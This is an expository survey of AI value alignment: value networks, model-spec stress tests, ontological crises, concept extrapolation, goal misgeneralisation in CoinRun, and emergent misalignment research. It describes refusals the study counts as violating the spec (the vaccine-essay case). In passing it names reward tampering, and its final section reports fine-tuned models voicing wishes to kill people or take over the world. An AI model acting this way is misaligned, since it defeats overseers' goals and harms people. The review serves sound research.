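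The network also records how important each concept is, on a scale from −1 (strongly opposed) to 1. Osman and d'Inverno require a general concept's importance to be an aggregate of the importance of the concepts directly below it, and they use a simple average in their examples. An average works badly when those concepts are rival interpretations. If the older people's community gives "even division of work" a 1 and "balanced give and take" a −1, fairness comes out at 0, although these people care a lot about fairness. Taking the maximum would avoid this and still satisfy the three formal properties that Osman and d'Inverno want: the order of the concepts makes no difference, equal inputs give the same output, and raising an input never lowers the result.

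### Written principles for language models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have to turn stated values into particular actions. Several write down principles and use them in training. The model then has to apply those principles to requests the writers never considered.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well such principles determine what a model does. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user who has to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. To make the choices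 harder, they also produced versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of the two values. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 requests, including a varied set of about 300,000.

Twelve models current in 2025 answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, a model wrote a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6), and the researchers scored the twelve real answers against this range. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

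These figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because every request was designed to set two values against each other. They also don't show that any particular set of principles is vague. The four companies don't train their models on the same document, so models from different companies could disagree even if each company's principles were perfectly clear.

The five OpenAI models provide a better test because they share a published document, the OpenAI Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave the document to three models from different companies and had them judge whether each answer complied with it. A verdict of "ambiguous" also counted as a flag, and the majority decided. The table shows the results for three samples of 1,000 requests, and its third column follows from the other two by subtraction.

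| Requests | All five answers pass | Some pass, some flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| The twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| The five OpenAI models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last column because if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer could have kept them. When they grouped requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, all five answers were flagged for 0.7 per cent of requests in the group with the least disagreement and 9.7 per cent in the group with the most. They also found contradictions when they read individual cases. Some requests could be dangerous but could also come from a legitimate researcher, so helping would break the document's safety rules and refusing would break its instruction to assume best intentions. Principles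 that conflict in this way resemble an abstract plan that has no refinement.

One user asked how to build tools for self-defence in a dangerous area. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways of staying safe. The judges passed all of these answers, although some were far more useful than others. By this measure, the document left the case open in about 18 per cent of the requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed.

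That leaves 77 per cent in which the judges passed some answers and flagged others. If the judges were right, the document ruled out some of the answers in most of these cases, and some models gave them anyway. So strong disagreement is a good way to find requests that deserve a closer look, but most of it doesn't show that the principles left the answer open. Some of the 77 per cent may still be open cases, since the judges could flag an answer just for being ambiguous.

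The reliability of these percentages depends on the judges, who often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of the answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36 per cent each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 found no fault because the curriculum contained nothing false, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate for leaving out two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the principles rather than carelessness. If so, "factual accuracy" needs to be specified as much as "fairness" does.

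Agreement between models doesn't prove that the principles settle a case, either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this violates the document's instruction to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. But the same document asks for factual accuracy, so one could defend the refusals, and the text alone doesn't clearly decide the case.

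When the principles permit several answers, a model's choices still follow a pattern. On the requests that divided the twelve models most, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data the companies used, as well as their written principles, could explain the differences. The company made less difference for some other values, such as business effectiveness, but individual models still varied widely, and some expressed such a value 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers had given those values less thought.

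## What becomes of a value when the model of the world changes

Even if an agent can translate its values between levels of abstraction, the levels themselves may turn out to be wrong. When the agent replaces its model of the world, the new model may have no exact counterpart to the variable the agent valued.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, and therefore the agent's utility. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent then can't work out how well any state of the world satisfies its goal.

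An agent could avoid this by valuing only its own sensory inputs, since the set of inputs it might receive stays the same whatever it believes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. In the town, an agent that valued only the doctor's reports would value forged reports just as much.

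De Blanc would prefer the programmers to specify a utility function for a model they understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, a program could then translate that function into every other model the agent might come to believe.

### A map between two models

De Blanc works with finite state models, whose states the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent senses something. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, contains the probabilities of each sensory input, which depend only on the model's current state.

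Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has the same actions and senses in both, and its utility function U covers only the states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that sends each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over the states t of the old one. The translated utility function is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t).

This is an average, as in Ruthenis's rule for moving up a level, but the weights here measure how closely a new state corresponds to each old one.

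The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to matching their states one to one. He therefore introduces a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensory inputs.

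To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q). It is zero when the approximate distribution Q equals the true one P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that are likely under P. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The maps φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both sensory terms, which would make the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his explanation of what the terms compare.) The agent's utility function doesn't appear in this expression. The agent picks the maps that give the best predictions and then applies them to whatever it values.

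De Blanc tested the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five locations. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. The only alternative de Blanc finds at all plausible is that it should stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected.

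De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. It found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve. The table shows the best map from ten runs, together with the translated utilities. The last column, which is not in his example, applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand in the third of the four old locations.

| New location | Matching old location | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old location 3 |
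|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because the agent can see the right end of the corridor in both models. A goal in the middle becomes slightly less precise, and the agent now assigns half the full value to standing in a position that its old model didn't include.

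Because the old model has only four locations and the new one has five, even the best pair of maps predicts some moves badly. In the new model, a step to the right from location 2 leads to location 3, but translating into the old model and back gives location 3 a probability of only 0.28 and location 4 most of the rest.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that the computation becomes infeasible for large models. The method doesn't yet cover continuous models, models with different time steps, or agents that get new sensors or motors. He also points out that even if the model doesn't change, programmers might specify utilities for only some of its states and want the agent to extend them to the rest. He doesn't say how the agent should do this, but suggests finding out how people do it.

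### Expansion, break and rescue

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis starts from how an agent acquired its values. The agent's model contains things at many levels at once, such as atoms and spiders. The model can be wrong, so some of the agent's habits may concern things that don't exist. Ruthenis distinguishes two ways learning can affect a value. In an expansion, the agent learns that the thing it values consists of parts. The thing remains as a summary of those parts, and the agent can go on valuing it. In a break, the agent learns that the thing doesn't exist, and it goes back to the earlier values from which it built this one.

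Suppose a nurse eases people's pain, makes sure they eat and keeps them company. She comes to believe that all three strengthen a vital force, and starts to care about that force. When she learns that it doesn't exist, she can go back to caring about people's pain, food and company, and perhaps combine them differently.

This works only if the nurse still has her earlier values. But on Ruthenis's own account, a compiled value replaces the goals that went into it, so she might find those earlier values weak or gone. Another nurse, whose parents taught her from childhood to value the vital force, may have no earlier values to return to.

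The proposal called "rescuing the utility function" is to keep values where possible when the model of the world changes. An article of that name on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the example of people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could despair that the universe contains only moving particles, or they could conclude that warmth was made of moving particles all along and value those particles as they had valued warmth. The article recommends the second reaction as a default: if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X, unless some further consideration changes this.

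The main argument is that "there is really no such thing as heat" combines the fact that heat consists of moving particles with the value judgement that heat could matter only if it were a basic ingredient of the universe. Physics doesn't imply that judgement, and it would be strange to require the universe to work exactly as our minds first represent it. Arbital applies the same reasoning to worries that happiness is "just neurons firing", or that nobody is responsible for anything because every choice has causes.

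Arbital concedes that consistency alone doesn't favour rescue. A person who has stopped caring about warmth and a person who cares about it as moving particles both have coherent values, and someone confused by the discovery that warmth is moving particles could become either. Arbital therefore appeals to what confused people already feel, assuming that few of them want to end up valuing nothing. This seems a fair way to argue, though it gives someone who has already stopped caring no reason to start again.

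The default works well for heat because the old concept closely matches the new one. It is less clear what to do if people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, "warmth". Arbital says that people might go on valuing both, as two physical kinds of warmth, or might change how they feel about them, in which case it isn't obvious what the old value should apply to.

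The same case can also be read as either a rescue or a break. Arbital suggests that good reductionists should explain how a thing exists if any part of it is real. By that standard, the nurse might say that "vital force" had always been a confused name for whatever distinguishes thriving patients from failing ones. Her value would then have expanded instead of breaking. Which description fits depends partly on how much of her old description of vital force she regards as essential, and the discovery doesn't determine that.

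### When "well" comes apart

The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that work in one world model break down in the next. He calls it "value splintering" when this makes a value, goal or reward function invalid. Concept extrapolation carries a concept from one world model to another, and value extrapolation does this for a value. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023), an introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from the context that defined it to a more general one. The word "safely" makes this definition demanding, since an agent can always extend a concept somehow.

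Physics has replaced its concepts several times. In his talk *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong lists Aristotle's elements and natural motions, Newton's forces and masses, the curved space-time of relativity, and the Hilbert spaces of quantum theory. His political example is a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist, and whose preferences are strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia was communist and included Croatia, loyalty to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia could favor the same choices. When the country broke up in the 1990s, people with all three loyalties had to decide what they had been loyal to.

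The same can happen to the word "well". Suppose being well turns out to consist of two things, good health and good mood. Everyone the town's doctor has seen had both or neither, so one digit per person was enough. Then a medicine arrives that restores people's health but leaves them miserable. Each person now has four possible states, and the town has 4³ = 64 instead of eight.

| Health | Mood | Seen before? | "Both" | "Either" | Average |
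|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Bad | No | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | Good | No | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bad | Bad | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If "well" means that both health and mood are good, the medicine doesn't make anyone well. If it means that either is good, the medicine makes everyone well. Two other yes-or-no rules, "good health" and "good mood", also fit everything the doctor has seen.

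The old data can't decide between these rules. Suppose the doctor has a thousand records of people whom everyone agreed to call well or unwell. "Both" gives the right answer in every case, and so does "either". The records are therefore equally probable under the two rules, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(both | records) / P(either | records) = P(both) / P(either).

The odds are the same after reading the records as before. Another million records of the same kind would leave them unchanged.

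A preference for simple rules doesn't help much either. "Both" and "either" are equally simple, since swapping good and bad turns one into the other. "Good health" and "good mood" are simpler than both of them, so an agent that favoured simplicity would end up caring about only one of the two things. (Researchers have trained AI systems on data in which two features always agree, to see what the systems do when the features separate.)

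The agent could also average over the two rules. If it considers "both" and "either" equally likely, a person with good health and a bad mood is worth 1/2. De Blanc's method can lead to the same number. Suppose that swapping health and mood leaves the new model unchanged, and that swapping good and bad leaves both models unchanged. Then their structure favours neither rule, and any map that respects these symmetries must match each mixed state to "well" with probability 1/2.

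This third answer is no more neutral than the other two. Suppose all three people are unwell in both respects, and the mayor wants as many people as possible to be well.

| Plan | Score under "both" | Score under "either" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore one person's health and mood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore two people's health and mood | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Restore everyone's health but nobody's mood | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

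Under the average, the second plan is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. Two healthy but miserable people count as exactly as good as one person who is well. This is a substantive view about health and mood that nobody in the town has ever expressed. Averaging makes sense as a hedge if one rule is correct and the agent doesn't know which, but if the townspeople have never formed a view, there may be no correct rule.

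Another option is to choose the more cautious definition of "well", but which one that is depends on how the word is used. If a clinic sends home everyone who is well, it is safer to require both good health and good mood. If a town locks up everyone who is unwell, it is safer to require only one of the two.

Arbital suggests imagining what someone would value if they had always known the truth. This gives a clear answer for heat. Someone who grew up knowing that health and mood don't always go together would have an opinion about cases where one is good and the other is bad, but that opinion would probably depend on the people they grew up among.

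*Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness in a similar way. Smiling usually goes with happiness, but people with frozen face muscles can clearly be happy without smiling. It is harder to say whether someone who can't form new memories is truly happy, or whether a simple program is happy if it prints "I am happy" for ever. People can widen the word to cover the new case or coin a new term for it. The post favours applying the word to the person but not the program, and calls this a judgement call. One reason to draw a line is to keep "happiness" useful for describing the world, but a word that does this well may not identify what people care about.

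### Keeping the old model

All of this assumes that the agent adopts the new model. It might instead keep the old one and fit new observations into it. Designers of many machine learning systems fix the features in advance, and learning changes only the numbers attached to them. Similarly, people still feel warmth the same way after learning about particles, and most engineers still calculate with Newton's forces. The argument is that if the old variable remains available, the agent faces no crisis and doesn't have to translate its value.

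This is right in many cases. If the agent can still compute the old variable from the new model, that variable is an ordinary coarse-graining of the new model, and the agent can value it as before. In the corridor, the agent could keep its goal by remembering that it wants to see the right end.

The objection is less convincing for the town. Someone who keeps the single digit still has to write down a 1 or a 0 for a patient with good health and a bad mood, which amounts to choosing one of the rules. But they may not notice that they are choosing. They might, for example, treat the mood as an error in the record and carry on as if "well" had always meant "healthy".

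The old model may also stop predicting correctly. Suppose that health and mood now change independently, each with probability 0.1 a week. Under "both", a person who counts as unwell has a 0.09 chance of being well next week if one of the two is good, but only 0.01 if neither is. Under "either", a person who counts as well remains so with probability 0.99 if both are good and 0.91 if only one is. So neither description is faithful, but "good health" is, because health stays the same with probability 0.9 whatever happens to mood. The same goes for "good mood". An agent that keeps to one digit per person, and chooses its meaning to get accurate forecasts, will therefore again track only health or only mood.

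An agent could keep its old model of the world, and accept worse forecasts, to preserve its old value. De Blanc notes that an agent with a fixed model is not very powerful, so its builders have a reason to let the model change.

### Armstrong's case for value generalisation

Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (31 August 2026) that these difficulties underlie most of what can go wrong in aligning AI with human values. He uses "value generalisation" to mean the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have met before, so the term means much the same as "value extrapolation".

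His argument, begun in an earlier post, starts from the claim that people and machines define their goals in terms of features of a model, such as money, lives or happiness, rather than the underlying physics. If the model changes, the goals may lose their definition. "Prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction even though nobody can define "human" or "suffering" rigorously for every possible future, because people understand it in ordinary cases and have some idea of how to extend it.

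He then claims that most alignment failures are failures to make such extensions. In Goodhart problems, a proxy works in the setting where it was first defined but fails once an AI aims at it. In reward tampering, the reward stops being information about the goal once the AI controls the channel that delivers the reward. He describes adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a system, as attacks on the link between a formal feature and the concept behind it.

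He next claims that a capable AI will seek out the cases where definitions fail. An optimiser looks for states with unusually high scores, and many of those it finds will lack the intended result. In the town, an agent that counts people as being well under "either" has a strong reason to use the medicine that makes them healthy but miserable, if it is cheap.

He also argues that it isn't enough for an AI to know how people would extend their values, since it could know the best course and not follow it. Developers would have to build the extension explicitly into the AI's goals. Progress on this will also make AI more capable in other ways, but progress on capabilities won't solve the problem of values. An agent that only wants to predict can refine a concept like heat and discard one like the vital force. Armstrong thinks an agent that wants to prevent suffering can't simply discard the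 concept of suffering and has to redefine it. He seems to allow less room for a break with the old concept than Ruthenis does, although both could agree that an agent that gives up a concept still needs something to care about in its place.

He concludes from this that researchers should work on value generalisation early, while AI systems are weaker and easier to control. He also believes that current language models lack the human ability to generalise strongly and won't develop it, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He says the work becomes more urgent if he is wrong about the models.

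The claim about most failures is plausible for Goodhart problems. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility in every state, an agent that maximises it can lose at most 2ε, just as an agent that misjudges every policy by at most 0.09 can lose at most 0.18. A large loss therefore requires the proxy to be badly wrong somewhere, often in cases its designers never considered. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for instance, the robot's proxy can match the person's utility exactly as long as the attributes it leaves out stay fixed.

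But supporting the word "most" would require a count of failures, and Armstrong only lists types. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also separates two problems that his claim treats as one. One is that the goal developers write down is only a proxy for what they want. The other is that training can't be relied on to produce a system with that written goal, however good the goal is. The second problem would remain even if someone had settled exactly how "well" applies to every mixed case. Armstrong could call that a failure of generalisation too, since the system would be extending its training wrongly, but then his claim would cover almost any mistake in a new situation and be less informative. He acknowledges that his case rests on a judgement call about whether all these problems belong together. He proposes to test this by attempting the project, through a research programme or a company, and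 seeing whether it "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems".

He also claims that alignment probably can't be divided into smaller, simpler problems, which he calls non-decomposability. His evidence comes largely from his own attempts to divide it. For example, an AI that is indifferent to being switched off won't resist, but it won't help either, and it might melt down the off button to make a commemorative coin. To know not to do this, the AI would have to understand what the button is for and weigh that against everything else that matters, which is the problem the designers were trying to avoid. He says other limited designs, such as AIs that may only answer narrow questions, work only because people can't use them for much.

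These examples show that several divisions failed for similar reasons, but they don't show that every division must fail. Combining partial solutions may also be enough, even if none of them solves a separate part of the problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this approach defence in depth. Its supporters accept that every alignment technique can fail, so they rely on several at once. If three techniques each fail independently in 10 per cent of dangerous situations, all three fail together in 0.1 per cent. If they all fail in the same situations, they fail together in 10 per cent.

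Dung and Mai therefore ask whether the techniques share their failures. If Armstrong is right that they all depend on concepts that break down in unfamiliar situations, they will tend to fail together, and the extra layers will add much less safety than they would if their failures were independent. His argument is more convincing as a warning about shared failures than as proof that nobody can divide the problem.

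In Armstrong's own research plan, an AI should first recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation in a way that matters to its values, then work out which features to use there, and finally reach a decision and keep improving it with outside feedback. The first step looks useful by itself. An agent in the town could notice that nobody has had good health and a bad mood before, and ask the doctor what to do, without taking a view on "both" or "either". Armstrong can reply that this step is still part of value generalisation, so focusing on it doesn't avoid the subject. The step is also harder than it looks, because every patient is new in some way. The agent already needs some idea of what the town means by "well" to see that a bad mood matters and a new haircut doesn't.

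## Experiments on extending a concept beyond its training cases

The town doctor's records can't show whether "well" means good health, good mood, both or either, because the two always went together. Machine learning researchers create this situation on purpose. They train a system on data in which two features always agree, so several concepts fit the data equally well. Then they test the system on cases where the features disagree to see which concept it learned.

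### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2022.

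The agents missed the coin a little less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so the failure was not quite total. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere. So the agents could learn the right goal, but only if the designers knew in advance which two features to separate.

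In another test, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training data left open whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was wrong, and the agent's preference for colour came from the training method.

Different parts of one agent can extend a concept differently. The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how good each situation is. The critic had learned to score being at the end wall most highly, whether or not a coin was visible. But the actor had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall passable, it went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

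### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed learning several concepts and choosing between them afterwards. In its running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. A picture of a cow in the desert would tell the two apart.

Their method, DivDis, needs labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from the new setting. It trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. In the first stage, training minimises

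Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(fᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The first term counts each head's errors on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled examples, which is zero when one head's answers give no information about the other's. The third stops a head from giving everything the same label by comparing its mix of answers with an expected mix p(y). The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers rather than opposite ones because a head that always contradicted another would be using the same feature.

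In the second stage, the program finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels them. The program then keeps the head whose predictions match the most labels.

Infinitely many classifiers may fit the training data, but Lee and colleagues treat two as equivalent if they agree on every unlabelled example. This groups the possible concepts, much as coarse-graining groups states.

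One test of DivDis uses training pictures that show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The score is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a method handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent, while a pair of separately trained networks reached 34.8. Using labels to pick the better network of the pair raised this only to 36.0, because labels can't help much if neither network has learned the right concept. With four labels, DivDis did better than two rival methods did with 128.

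DivDis doesn't always score highest. On a set of celebrity photographs in which the misleading correlation was only partial, it scored 55.0 per cent and the best competing method scored 81.1. But that method needed extra information about which group each photograph belonged to. Without it, the method scored 40.6 per cent, while DivDis still scored 55.0. Lee and colleagues have published their code.

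The town shows a limit of the method. Suppose the doctor's new patients divide evenly among the four combinations of health and mood. "Good health" and "good mood" are then independent, with no mutual information, whereas "both" and "either" share about 0.12 bits. A two-headed program should therefore come up with "good health" and "good mood". If the doctor says that a healthy but miserable patient isn't well, it will settle on "good mood", although "both" fits her answer just as well. A program that had found all four rules would need two answers:

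| Patient | "Good health" | "Good mood" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy but miserable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ill but cheerful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using more heads can help. In a simple two-dimensional problem, Lee and colleagues used 20 heads to cover the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data. But the designers still have to choose how many heads to use, and the person answering has to know what "well" should mean for these patients.

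### Aligned AI's tests

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, divides the problem into the same two stages. It published an image test called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the word and the expression conflict. The program must produce one classifier for words and one for expressions, and its score is their average accuracy on an even mix of all four combinations of word and expression. A program that learned only the words could score 75 per cent, since it would get every word right and half the expressions.

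The test is harder when few of the unlabelled pictures show a conflict. The company reported a score of 92.5 per cent when only a tenth of them showed one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures this difficulty with the spurious ratio, the share of cases in which the misleading feature gives the right answer. The ratio is 1 if the two features always agree and 0.5 if they are unrelated. With a tenth of the pictures in conflict, it is 0.9, and the correct word and expression classifiers share about 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. A method that rewards independence between classifiers, such as DivDis, therefore pushes away from the correct pair. According to Aligned AI, DivDis works best when about half the pictures conflict.

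In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe how the company then applied its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to an agent in the game CoinRun. The agent first trains as usual, with the coin always on the right. It then explores 50 levels where the coin is elsewhere, without receiving rewards. ACE compares these levels with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions, which turn out to correspond to going right and getting the coin. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each function and picks one. The agent then practises in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

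They tested four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: keeps moving right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The gains are real if the figures are right, but Armstrong and colleagues go too far in claiming to have solved the CoinRun challenge. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. They don't compare it with an agent trained on true rewards in the new levels, so it's hard to say how many of those misses came from a lack of skill. Their claim that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment is true of the averaging agent, but the person's choice of picture is information about the reward, and it accounts for more than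 6 of the 16 points.

Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, describes the last step differently, saying that ACE itself tests which candidate better explains the new data. But the new levels contained no rewards, so exploring them couldn't show which candidate was right.

ACE is proprietary, so outside researchers can't rerun it, and these results rely on the company's own account. Kahn adds that the achievement would have to hold up in real-world testing.

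### How broadly language models generalise

Since 2025, much of the research on this question has used language models. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, may teach the model something much more general than those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

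The examples fit several concepts, such as "write insecure code", "deceive the user" and "be malicious". The original study's control groups help to separate these concepts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't arise when the model learned from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational. So neither coding practice nor the security flaws were enough to cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of the code seems to have mattered.

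The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. In their own much larger test, GPT-4o and twelve open models completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another language model rated the answers. One sentence began with a betrayal by someone trusted. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, whereas the same model trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

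Schreiber and Goldstein compared two versions of each model, one trained on insecure code and one on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the same kinds of training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models, and found lower alignment after insecure code in all four. Both Qwen models also have more than 200 billion parameters, so the two studies' results are compatible.

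The subject of the training examples matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all twelve models they tested became misaligned. Medical advice is closer to their test sentences, which also concern safety and harm. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts from outside the training subjects to test models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, and found misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent respectively. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 6 per cent for code, because the questions and criteria differ.

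Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. Models trained on insecure code had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the task by the last copy saved before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill. So the same examples can teach a narrow or a broad concept, depending on how the model is trained. But stopping early never worked as well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much sooner.

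Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with changes to the training schedule. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data as closely and stayed better aligned. Both results can be right, since a model may do a task almost as well without fitting the examples as closely.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent changes in a model's values are responses to something as superficial as the length of the training answers. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced misalignment, about 40 safe examples removed it, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid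 repair largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The study covers only one model and mainly one dataset, and it is stronger evidence against easy repair than against the original effect.

Researchers disagree about why narrow examples have such broad effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes them to the erosion of earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment fell further in models that started out better aligned, which fits this account, though they warn that the result may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes instead that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already represent. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that such a broad change is easier for a model to learn than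 a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward.

The educational control seems to favour the second explanation, since simple erosion wouldn't obviously depend on why someone wanted the code. But both explanations could be partly right, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the question as open. It also argues against reporting a single rate of misalignment, since different fine-tuned models can go wrong in different ways.

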